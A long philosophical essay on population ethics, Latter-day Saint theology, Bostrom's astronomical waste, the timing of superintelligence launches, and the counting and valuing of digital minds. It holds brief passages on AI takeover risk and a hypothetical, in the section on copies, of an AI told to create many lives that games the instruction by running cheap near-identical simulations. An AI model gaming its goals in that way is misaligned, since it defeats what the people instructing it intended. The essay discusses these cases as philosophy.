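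W. W. Phelps proposed an older theory in 1845, that Satan offered to save people in their sins, whatever they did. The scholar Terryl Givens develops it by arguing that agency needs reliable consequences, so rewarding people regardless of what they choose threatens it as much as force does. Barlow adds some guesses, including that Satan wanted to stop evolution before it produced humans, and that he would have left God in plain view, which would have given people little freedom. The Church has no official answer.

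The choice of theory matters for anyone who wants to protect agency. A guardian who padlocks Ana and Ben's sluice gate at a sensible level coerces them. Letting them set the gate however they like and then quietly draining every flood would coerce nobody, but it would fail Givens's test.

Casting Satan out was a use of force. Believers can say that God used it only against someone bent on destroying everyone else's agency, much as the police may stop a kidnapper. Section 132 is harder to defend, because it fits badly with the Latter-day Saint teaching that nobody may coerce people even for good ends. It requires a man who wants a second wife to get his first wife's consent, but if she rejects the law after he has taught it to her, he may marry without her consent, and God will destroy her. God makes a similar threat against Smith's wife, Emma, by name. These threats might count as the consequences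 that Givens thinks agency requires, but so would a robber's threat to kill you unless you hand over your money.

Conflict between gods gets much less attention. Exalted couples rule their own descendants, and God describes his house as "a house of order", in which everyone lives under his law. The couples presumably have little to fight about as a result, but only because they all accept the same authority.

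### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, an American technologist and Latter-day Saint, is also a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to take people far beyond present human limits. Cannon thinks that transhumanists who expect to succeed should already believe in something like God. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, makes the case from five assumptions:

1. Courage, called "faith" in earlier versions: our civilization probably won't go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
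2. Alignment: either we probably will go extinct first, or we will probably centralize power once we are superhuman, or superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
3. Decentralization: once superhuman, we will probably decentralize power.
4. Simulation: either we will probably go extinct first, or we probably won't create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
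5. Fecundity: once superhuman, we probably will create many such worlds.

Courage and decentralization rule out two of the three options under alignment, which leaves compassion. Courage and fecundity do the same under simulation, which leaves a creator. Together, these conclusions imply that superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are, and that one of them probably made our world. Cannon thinks a compassionate creator may qualify as God, but doesn't claim to have proved that God exists, only that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in such a creator.

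The simulation premise generalizes an argument of Bostrom's and depends on how many emulated histories there are for each original one. If each original history has 999 emulated copies, and you can't tell which kind you live in, the chance that yours is an emulation is 99.9 percent. Fecundity is therefore a prediction about what advanced civilizations do. Cannon says we may have moral and practical reasons to make such assumptions come true, but he doesn't claim in this argument that a world is better just because it contains more people.

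The first problem is the word "probably." Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, cites a survey in which people took it to mean anything from 45 to 85 percent. At 45 percent, an event and its opposite can both be probable, and the deduction fails. Cannon can fix this by requiring more than 50 percent, as Wójtowicz notes, but the uncertainties still compound. If we have a 70 percent chance of surviving and, if we survive, a 70 percent chance of creating many worlds, the chance of both is only 49 percent. If other civilizations create worlds only if ours would, the probability that someone created our world is also slightly below half. In this example, courage and fecundity are both true, but the simulation premise is false. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, which is not among Cannon's premises, could push the figure back above 99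 percent, because emulated worlds would contain so many more people.

The step from shared power to compassion is weaker. Cannon argues that as more people gain the ability to destroy a civilization, it will wreck itself or stagnate unless they become kinder. Cannon expects the survivors to cooperate so fully that nobody could tell their cooperation from compassion. Wójtowicz finds this unconvincing and asks whether the compassion would extend to other superhumans, animals or artificial intelligence. Nuclear powers have mostly avoided fighting each other, but they still keep billions of chickens in cages. A superhuman civilization would need some other reason to be good to creatures that can't threaten it, including those it creates.

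An earlier version of the argument gives a civilization a reason to treat the creatures it makes well. The civilization may suspect that someone created its own world, and so treat its creatures as it thinks its creator should treat it. This is a decent moral reason but a poor guarantee of good treatment, since treating its creatures well can't change how its creator has already decided to treat it.

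Compassion is also in tension with fecundity. A civilization that emulates our evolutionary history many times would also emulate the Black Death many times, and the more compassionate it is, the less likely it seems to do that. Cannon could reply that a history like ours is the only way to raise new gods, which is roughly what Latter-day Saints believe about life on earth, but the argument would then need that belief as another premise.

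Two more of Wójtowicz's objections seem less serious. The first is that humanity can't both produce superhumans and come from them. But the civilization that made ours need not be the one we become, just as a person can have parents and later become one. The second is that the argument assumes its conclusion by assuming that superhumans will exist. But the argument assumes only that our descendants will be superhuman, which doesn't imply that any superhumans exist now.

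### What Cannon concludes about creating AI

Bostrom has since argued that humanity probably lives within a "cosmic host" of powerful superintelligences, which could be distant civilizations, the operators of a simulation or a divine being. The members of this host may share norms of cooperation. He thinks the host might want us to build superintelligence if it respects those norms and becomes a good "cosmic citizen", and might care more about whether we get this right than how soon we do it.

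Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, agrees with nearly all of this and calls the host God. Cannon compares making AI to raising children and says we should teach the host's norms to our children, "natural and artificial". In this account, Christ raises others up to share God's glory, while Satan tries to rise above everyone else, and a superintelligence might follow either example. Cannon advises against counting on logic or evolution to make AI cooperative, and recommends that people build mechanisms of coordination and formally spread their power across them so that no singleton emerges.

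You can accept that advice without believing in a host. The host adds a motive, but nobody knows what its norms are. Cannon takes them from Christianity, and someone with another religion would propose different ones. Bostrom suggests that a host might oppose civilizations likely to build badly behaved AI, which raises the question about threats again.

Cannon (2015), in *Religion and Superintelligence*, expects the line between human and machine intelligence to blur until it is meaningless, and sees no technical reason why software couldn't hold religious beliefs. Such beliefs would not make it safe, because a religious superintelligence might turn out "sublimely compassionate or horribly oppressive". Cannon does not call for creating as many AI systems as possible.

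### Be fruitful and multiply

The most famous religious call to have children is Genesis 1:28, in which God tells the first humans to "be fruitful and multiply" and fill the earth. In Section 132 of the Latter-day Saint Doctrine and Covenants, God calls multiplying "my commandment". Many natalists, who want people to have more children, also read Genesis as a commandment. Genesis 1:28 is the favorite Old Testament verse of American evangelical natalists, ahead of the psalm that compares sons to arrows and blesses the man whose quiver is full. Most of these evangelicals want only devout Christians to have more children, but a few want everyone to.

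Calvin Beisner, an evangelical who defends this reading, points out that the verbs are imperatives, but many imperatives in Genesis are not commands. A king tells Abraham to live wherever he likes, and Rebekah's family sends her off to be married with a wish for countless descendants. God also tells the sea creatures to be fruitful and multiply, though they can't disobey a command. The Israelites believed that God decided whether women conceived, and when Rachel demands children from Jacob, he angrily asks whether he is God. Most scholars who have examined the question closely, such as Norbert Lohfink, conclude that the verse is a blessing and not a command. Laurence Turner and David Clines think it is both.

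A blessing in ancient Israel meant prosperity, such as rain, good harvests, healthy animals and a long life. Children counted as a blessing because they made their parents better off. The early Israelites farmed rocky hill country with more land than people to work it, and over a third of their children died before age five. A child who lived soon produced more than it ate, and grown sons looked after their parents in old age. If another child would leave a family or a country worse off, it isn't a blessing in this sense, and a couple who choose not to have one aren't refusing the blessing in Genesis.

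Filling the earth, unlike eternal increase, is also a task that people can finish. After that, they need only enough births to replace the dead.

Natalists have a better argument from comparing Genesis with the Babylonian epic *Atrahasis*. In the epic, humans multiply until their noise disturbs the gods, who send a flood and afterwards limit the population through infertility and infant death. In Genesis, God tells the survivors of the flood to be fruitful and multiply. The biblical scholar Isaac Kikawada concludes that Genesis favors unlimited reproduction. But in Genesis God sends the flood because of human violence. This rules out overpopulation as the reason for the disaster, but it doesn't mean that there will always be enough room.

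The land soon can't support both Abraham's herds and those of his nephew Lot, and their herdsmen quarrel. Beisner says that Lot lacked faith in God to provide, but the narrator reports the shortage as a fact, and Abraham himself suggests that they separate. Abraham's son Isaac gives up two contested wells before he finds one that nobody disputes, and only then does he say that his people will be fruitful in the land. Later, the Israelite tribe of Dan solves its own shortage of land by killing the "quiet and unsuspecting" people of Laish and settling there.

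God puts other things ahead of numbers in these stories. He drowns nearly everyone and starts again with Noah's household, and at Mount Sinai he proposes to destroy the Israelites and rebuild the nation from Moses alone. This gives parents no reason to have fewer children, though, because God selects among people who have already been born. A natalist could reply that more births make it more likely that someone like Noah will be born.

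Malcolm Collins, an American advocate of larger families, cares about what descendants become. In Based Camp's *Tract 1 Building an Abrahamic Faith*, Collins describes asking his children whether their descendants a hundred thousand or a million years from now would seem more like humans or more like a god. He thinks most reasonable people would say a god. The stated goal is "the intergenerational flourishing of our family", which means improvement across generations. A large family might help by making it more likely that someone is still around in a million years, but its size is then a means to that goal. Unlike Smith, Collins expects godhood for distant descendants rather than for anyone alive today.

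### Humans as creators

If humans can become gods, or already resemble them by creating new minds, they may owe something to what they create. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, suggests using our intuitions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to test old claims about God. Some theists think humans owe God worship because he made them. If that were the reason, an AGI would seem to owe us worship too. Anyone who finds this absurd has some evidence that any duty to worship God comes from something else, such as his goodness.

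If making an AGI would oblige us to look after its well-being, then God should have to look after ours, which makes the world's suffering harder to explain. If God has no such duty, perhaps we wouldn't either. The two cases may differ because humans are far from perfectly good, but a believer who treats them differently has to say which difference matters. Cannon's superhumans face the same question for every world they create.

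Brecka raises one possible reason to create AGI. Some theists think the world is more valuable because God made it, and by analogy an AGI might be more valuable because humans made it. The analogy is with a single created world, so it gives little help in judging whether a second or a millionth AGI would be worth as much as the first.

These questions concern machines that nobody has built yet. The economist Tyler Cowen reports in *Can AI Help Us Find God?* that the Latter-day Saints' church accepts today's AI as a tool for religious learning, so long as it doesn't replace the connection with God. Accepting AI as a study aid is far from accepting it as a spirit child. Cowen notes that Pope Leo XIV has been warier and has warned that AI could deaden our emotional lives. That warning concerns AI's effects on its users, not whether a machine could itself be a moral patient.

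## Total utilitarianism and the settlement of space

Anyone who adds up welfare across people and thinks most lives are good has a secular reason to want as many good lives as possible, but Earth can support only a limited number. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while the rest of the universe remains unsettled.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom limits the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars in total. People might reach much more of the universe, but the larger the region, the more likely aliens are to reach some of it first.

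The cautious version of the estimate assumes that people stay biological and that an average star can support ten billion of them. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, a century's delay prevents 10²³ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents about 30 trillion lives, which Bostrom rounds down to "over ten trillion".

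In the bolder version, minds run on computers. Bostrom uses others' estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star.

| | Biological people | Computed people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star at one time | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
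| People in the supercluster at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

These losses consist of people who never come to exist, because the stars that could have supported them burn whether or not anyone is there to use their energy.

The figures could be wrong by a factor of a million and still be enormous. The argument depends more on the assumption that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this assumption undemanding, because people commonly think that even today's lives are worth living, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide lives at least as good. But if the settlers' lives were worse than no life at all, settling space would be a disaster on the same scale.

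### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up technology, even if each second of delay in settling space means 30 trillion fewer lives. At that rate, an engineer who brought settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity. But slower technology would only delay settlement, while extinction would prevent it altogether.

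Suppose a settled supercluster would last until a fixed date a billion years from now, and every year would be equally good. If people have a 99 percent chance of settling it, raising the chance to 100 percent is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. If the chance is only 50 percent, one more percentage point is worth nearly 20 million years, and at 9 percent it is worth 100 million. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". People could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades.

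The number of people per star does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. The comparison depends on how long the future could last. Bringing settlement forward by ten years gains one hundred-millionth of the total. If doing so adds one in a million to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is about a hundred times the gain.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom coined the term "astronomical waste" for the loss from delaying expansion into space, but writers now often use it for the loss from never expanding, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

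The argument depends heavily on counting a good life in the distant future as much as one today. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a year's delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom says that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting. Even if he is right, safety's advantage over speed is much more sensitive to discounting. Most utilitarians avoid the problem by rejecting discounting in moral questions.

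### Racing to build AI

On the total view, getting the benefits sooner is not enough to justify a company racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A better reason might be that waiting is also dangerous, since a war or an engineered pandemic could end civilization and superintelligence might help prevent it. If so, the best policy is to keep waiting while each year of safety work raises civilization's odds of survival by more than that year's other dangers lower them.

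Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction per year. The best time to launch is about 29 years from now, when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9 percent. If the other dangers carry a 0.5 percent risk per year, the best wait is about 14 years, and the risk at launch is about 4.5 percent. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. These techniques may lead actors to launch sooner by making a launch look survivable.

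None of this supports a permanent ban on superintelligence. If people can't settle space without it, such a ban would forfeit nearly everything Bostrom wants to protect.

People who give priority to those now alive reach a different answer. Bostrom (2026) calculates it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but does not endorse it as his final conclusion. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97 percent. If the resulting medical advances added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

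Bostrom's model also allows for waiting. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months for people now alive and 29 years on the total view. Almost all of the difference comes from the risk each view counts against waiting. On the total view, it is the 0.1 percent chance that everyone dies within the year. For people now alive, it is the 2.5 percent chance that any given person dies within the year, so they should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to about 19 percent. In other versions of the model, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because safety researchers learn faster once they have the actual system to study.

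The 2026 paper does not contradict the 2003 one, which already held that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance safety against speed. Bostrom leaves the analysis for future generations to later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds these priorities infuriating, since a rushed launch could prevent that later work from ever appearing. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in exchange for very long lives. This doubt seems plausible, though Haggstrom cites no survey. Haggstrom thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Many people also care whether humanity continues after them, and the model does not include that concern.

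Some who favor speed argue that an AI that killed everyone could settle space itself, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave nobody to settle it. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that alignment work, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, may well be neutral on the total view unless it makes future minds more likely to be conscious. A commenter on the same post replies that nearly all future value would come from beings who deliberately try to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity, which would make the AI's goals very important.

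Barnett's point is a serious objection to equating human extinction with the loss of everything, but it does less to restore the case for speed. Suppose an AI civilization has a 10 percent chance of being worthless and would otherwise be as good as ours. Avoiding a percentage point of takeover risk is then still worth a million years of delay. The calculation changes if AI successors are as likely to be much better off than people as they are to have worthless lives. A total utilitarian would then have no reason, apart from the deaths themselves, to prefer that humans keep control.

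Other advocates of speed doubt that anyone can predict a policy's effects a billion years from now. Economists still disagree about the effects of housing rules over twenty years. But this doubt applies more to shaping a distant civilization than to preventing extinction, because if humanity died out and nothing replaced us, there would be no future people.

### Fewer and happier people

Bostrom's estimate counts lives, but on the total view lives matter only for the welfare they contain. Suppose a star could support either ten billion people at welfare 1 or one billion at welfare 11. A total utilitarian would choose the smaller population because its total welfare is higher, even though nine billion fewer people would exist.

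Someone who wanted as many agents as possible would choose the ten billion. They would also favor simpler minds, because halving the computation each mind needs doubles the number a star can power. On the total view, this is an improvement only if each simpler mind has more than half the welfare of the mind it replaces.

The best future might even contain only one person. Tarsney and Thomas mention a single individual spanning the galaxy, though they add that the futures people most want to pursue usually contain very many people. Whether one person or many would be best depends, as in the example of the hundred units of resources, on how much welfare each additional unit brings. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, which suggests spreading resources widely. But future technology might let people use resources to expand their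 minds or prolong their lives indefinitely, and the returns might then fall more slowly. Some digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, which gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources.

### Replies to the Repugnant Conclusion

By the same arithmetic, the better outcome can also be a larger population whose lives use few resources and are barely good. If the star could instead support ten trillion people at welfare 0.01, their total would be 100 billion, about nine times that of the billion happy people. A total utilitarian in charge of settlement would have to choose the ten trillion. This is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which the mere addition argument supports without assuming the total view.

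Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) collects reasons to distrust the feeling that it must be wrong. Nobody can picture such large numbers, and people are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. They may also imagine themselves as members of both populations and selfishly prefer the happier one, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. These are good reasons for caution, but anyone who still finds the conclusion repugnant after correcting for them has to overrule a strong conviction to accept it. A settler who acted on it would give up a billion excellent lives for a larger population whose lives are barely worth living.

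A critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies a stronger form of the Sadistic Conclusion, which Tarsney and Thomas consider arguably worse. Suppose the critical level is 0.5 and settlers fill the supercluster with 10²³ people, each with a welfare of 0.4 and a life well worth living. Each person subtracts 0.1 from the value of the world, so together they lower it by 10²². Ten billion people in extreme torment, each with a welfare of −1,000, would lower it by only about 10¹³. On this view, settling the supercluster would be a billion times worse than creating the ten billion tormented people.

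Another option is to count only people who will exist whatever anyone does. Creating Parfit's huge population then does no good, because its members would exist only if someone created them. But this view also makes extinction far less important. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that existing people would lose about 40 years of life each if they went extinct, assuming they would not live to enjoy the settlement of space. He called that a large disaster, but in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty and disease.

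Counting this way also leaves most future people unprotected. Nearly any major policy changes when couples conceive, and therefore which children they have. If a government ruins the soil, most of the people farming it two centuries later would never have existed under a better policy, so the ruin is not worse for them. Zuber and colleagues add that this approach may not even rule out the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose two possible populations share no members, and no one in the larger one could have had more than a barely good life. There may then be no reason to prefer the smaller one.

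The 2021 statement offers a different reply. Its 29 authors, who include Greaves and Tarsney, take no joint position on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. Late in life, Parfit also decided it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

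Accepting that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate removes the best-known objection to the total view, but it gives no reason to hold that view and doesn't settle which population to create. It also weakens other objections, since a defender of critical levels can ask why implying the Sadistic Conclusion should disqualify a theory if implying the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't. Some proponents of this position are reassured that real populations are limited, so the choice may never arise in practice, but that is less reassuring if people plan to settle ten trillion stars.

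### Average welfare in a very large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view no longer avoids the Repugnant Conclusion or Bostrom's enormous numbers once the average includes enough beings whom the choice doesn't affect, such as animals that died long ago or aliens in distant galaxies. Without those beings, the view seems to avoid both, because multiplying a population doesn't change its average welfare.

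Suppose ten people each have welfare 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2, for a total of 20, or add twenty people at 1.5, for a total of 40. Suppose there are also some beings at welfare 0 whom neither option affects.

| Unaffected beings | Average after raising the ten | Average after adding twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0388 |

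If nobody else exists, it is better on the average view to raise the welfare of the ten people. If there are more than ten unaffected beings, it is better to add the twenty new people, as it is on the total view. With a thousand unaffected beings, adding people produces twice as much total welfare as raising the ten, and nearly twice the average. Twenty more people hardly change the size of such a large population, so the average rises almost in proportion to the total.

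The average view matches the total view only if the unaffected beings have an average welfare of zero. In general, it comes to rank options as a critical-level view does, with the threshold at the unaffected beings' average welfare. If the thousand beings were at 1.6, adding people at 1.5 would make things worse.

The real number of unaffected beings is probably huge. Counting only mammals, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals have died since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since then and that a tenth of them die each year. Even if they give each animal less weight than a human because it has fewer neurons and a shorter life, the past mammals count for as much as 23 trillion people.

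They then compare preventing a catastrophe, which allows 10¹⁷ future people to live at welfare 2, with raising ten billion present people from welfare 1 to 1.5. On the average view, preventing the catastrophe is about twice as good if there are no unaffected beings, about 4,000 times as good if there are 10¹³ at welfare zero, and about 40 million times as good if there are 10²⁰. The last ratio is almost exactly the same as on the corresponding critical-level view. Someone who rejects the total view in favor of the average view may therefore still have to treat extinction as overwhelmingly important. However, these figures compare outcomes, and Tarsney and Thomas leave open how someone who holds the average view should treat a risk of extinction.

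The Repugnant Conclusion returns in a similar way. If the unaffected beings have an average welfare of zero or less, adding enough barely good lives is better on the average view than adding a few excellent ones. If their average is below zero, as it may be if most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, it can even be better to add many lives worse than nothing than a few excellent ones. For example, if there are a million animals at −1, adding 300 people at −0.5 raises the average more than adding ten people at 10.

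Many egalitarian views similarly come to resemble views that give extra weight to gains for the worse off. One exception gives each person less weight the higher they rank in welfare, with the weights shrinking toward zero. In a large world, this view can imply that adding excellent lives makes things worse because many slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion, which seems crazy to them.

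A defender of the average view could ignore everyone whom present actions can't affect, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. Ignoring them may also make little difference, because most choices will hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and those animals may include ten trillion mammals.

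People who hold the average view can also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Milky Way hold the average view while people in the Andromeda galaxy hold the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send proof of it. The average would then include so many lives with welfare near zero that people in the Milky Way would start choosing almost as total utilitarians do.

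### Who loses when welfare is summed

If people's welfare can be measured on one scale, adding it up settles every dispute. Suppose Ana wants the water high and Ben wants it low. If high water raises Ana's welfare by 5 and lowers Ben's by 4, the water should be high. If the gain and the loss are equal, either level will do.

But maximizing the total doesn't guarantee Ben anything. If flooding the valley would give ten thousand farmers 0.01 each and kill Ben, whose remaining life is worth 80, the flood would raise the total by 20. The people who benefit don't have to exist yet. Painlessly replacing everyone alive with the same number of slightly happier people would also raise the total, provided that the newcomers gained more than the dead lost.

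Enormous futures make this much worse. If the supercluster held 10²³ people at a time for a billion years, about 10³⁰ people would live there in total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth ten billion lives, and a total utilitarian who could achieve it only by killing a billion people would have a reason to do so. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's later claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This holds even if there will be only 10¹⁶ future people. Haggstrom had written in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this literally.

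Utilitarians usually reply that people who kill for the greater good tend to miscalculate, and that societies with firm rights do better in the long run. Both claims are probably true, but the reply makes Ben's safety depend on a prediction about the effects of firm rights.

Limiting the sum to people now alive doesn't protect individuals either. If 97 percent of people died and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. The best time to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want it early than people who are comfortable and secure. In his basic model, where AI risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch once the risk has dropped to 48 percent, while someone who expects sixty more should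 wait until it reaches 13 percent. Adding up everyone's expected years yields a single best date, and a young person who would have preferred to wait has no further grounds to object.

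## Digital minds that can be copied

In Bostrom's bolder estimate, each star in the supercluster powers 10²⁵ digital minds, or minds that run on computer hardware. Given enough computers to run them, a population of digital minds could double in the time it takes to copy some files, while human populations take decades. Anyone who wants more agents therefore has to decide whether a copy counts as another agent.

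### Counting one model

Suppose a company trains one AI model and runs it on a thousand servers, all using the same weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Each server handles 50 conversations at a time, and each conversation lasts ten minutes. The company is testing the model, so every conversation follows one of 500 scripts, and engineers have turned off the randomness in the model's answers. Two conversations with the same script are therefore identical.

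| What counts as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 |
| A running instance on a server | 1,000 |
| A conversation in progress now | 50,000 |
| A conversation at any time today | 7.2 million |
| A distinct experience today, if the model has any | 500 |

If real users replaced the scripts and no two had the same conversation, the last number would rise to 7.2 million, with no change to the model or the servers.

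Researchers use several of these counts. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session as one agent. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can support at once per megawatt while each meets a target response speed. By that measure, the same machines may support more agents if the buyer accepts slower answers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts by the role a system plays in someone's life. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds.

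These are all reasonable ways to plan a data center or forecast a market, but they are awkward for someone who values agents for their own sake. Weights on a disk pursue no goals, so they aren't an agent until someone runs them. An AI may pursue a goal during a ten-minute conversation, but if each conversation is an agent, the company can double its agents per day by cutting every conversation in half. Running instances seem like a better unit, but they have no sharp boundary either. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that we could think of each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side, and so count one computer as several running the same program.

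### Whether a copy is worth as much as the original

Even if copies are separate agents, they may be worth less than originals. Kent tests this with a thought experiment. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Doctors can scan their brains, and programmers can continue their lives in a computer simulation rich enough to make those lives good. Nobody outside will ever observe the simulations, which have no effect on the rest of the world. The programmers can run N different people once each or run Alice N times, with every run identical in every detail. They can run the lives at the same time or one after another, but Kent sees no good reason to think the timing matters.

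If each life is worth V, N copies of Alice and N different people are both worth N × V. Copying Alice takes one brain scan instead of N, so anyone who just adds up the value of lives should fill the computers with Alice. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. On the view Kent calls replication inferiority, N copies are worth less than N different people. On the stronger view, replication futility, the N copies are worth no more than a single Alice.

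Someone might accept futility because the universe already contains Alice's life, and repeating it adds nothing for her or anyone else. Or they might think that identical runs produce only one experience between them. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter. Parfit came close to accepting futility when he imagined a machine that destroys him and builds two replicas. He noted that the replicas' lives would together be twice as long as the rest of his, but he still judged duplication about as good as ordinary survival.

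The argument that copies are worth less than different people often begins with diminishing returns, which don't apply to copies of Alice. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we tire of oranges, but no Alice remembers the other runs and nobody is watching them, so nobody can tire of her. Fairness is a better reason to choose N different people, since it seems unjust to give Alice a billion lives and Bob none. But fairness doesn't show that a copy is worth less, because if Alice's scan were the only one to succeed, running her twice would deprive nobody.

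Kent argues that whatever is true of exact copies must be almost true of near-copies. If a glitch in one run briefly changes the shade of a single point in Alice's vision, that run can't be worth a whole life more than an exact copy would be. This matters if someone tells an AI to create as many human lives as possible, because the AI might find the human life that takes the fewest resources to simulate and run it everywhere. If it were told that identical lives don't count, it could vary each one by a trivial detail.

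Better instructions would need a measure of the distance between any two lives, and a rule for discounting lives that are close together. Kent doesn't offer a specific rule, and simple ones fail. Suppose the first life is worth 1, and each further life adds its distance from the nearest existing life, up to a maximum of 1. A thousand exact copies are then worth 1, but a thousand lives at a distance of 0.01 from one another are worth about 11, and a million such lives are worth about 10,000. If a near-copy takes less than a hundredth of the resources a new person does, the AI should still mass-produce near-copies under this rule. To prevent that, the rule would also have to cap the total value of a group of similar lives.

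Near-copies might also be unavoidable in a large population, even if nobody is ever copied. If all possible lives fall into a finite number of groups of very similar lives, any population larger than the number of groups must include two lives from the same group. Nobody knows whether the number of groups is larger or smaller than the 10³⁸ people in Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster.

Discounting copies would help avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population Z of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Kent suggests that such lives might be very similar in their drabness, in which case Z is worth much less than its total welfare. But discounting would also strengthen the case for giving resources to Nozick's Utility Monster, because it is a single being and its welfare would not be discounted.

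The strongest objection to the discount concerns bad lives. Suppose a thousand identical copies of Alice are in agony and someone can end the pain of 999 of them. If replication futility applies to suffering, ending their pain achieves nothing because the same agony still exists in the last copy, which is very hard to believe. The view also threatens ordinary morality if space is infinite and every arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, as in some physical theories that Donahue discusses. Every drowning child then has exact counterparts, some of whom drown and some of whom are rescued, so a rescue never changes which lives the universe contains.

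A defender of discounting copies can apply the discount only to good lives, and only when deciding whether to create them. A second Alice might then be hardly worth creating, yet have the same claims as anyone else once she existed. This avoids the worst results but doesn't explain why repetition should reduce the value of happiness but not the badness of pain.

Kent also worries that if similar lives are worth less, someone will argue that some disfavored group of humans are all alike. Kent suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely far apart, for all practical purposes. It is less clear whether that should also apply to two sheep or two worker ants.

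### How many digital minds there could be

Shiller tries to predict how many digital minds people will create. Since nobody can reliably tell which AI systems would be moral patients, Shiller counts plausible candidates. A system qualifies, whether or not it is conscious, if it has several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence.

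For some comparisons, Shiller also scores how fully a system has these traits. Each trait gets 1, 2 or 3 points, and Shiller squares the sum and divides it by 225, so that a perfect score is 1. A virtual friend that gets 2 for navigation and 3 for everything else scores 0.87. The lowest possible sum, 5, still gives a score of 0.11, so nine systems that barely show any of the traits have the same combined score as one that fully shows them all.

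Shiller makes the estimate in two ways, one based on demand and the other on supply. For demand, Shiller goes through possible uses, such as friends, therapists, secretaries and game characters, and guesses how many customers will adopt each. For supply, Shiller projects the world's AI computing power and assumes that 0.01 percent of it will run digital minds in the moderate scenario and 0.1 percent in the optimistic scenario, which also assumes faster growth in computing power.

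| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
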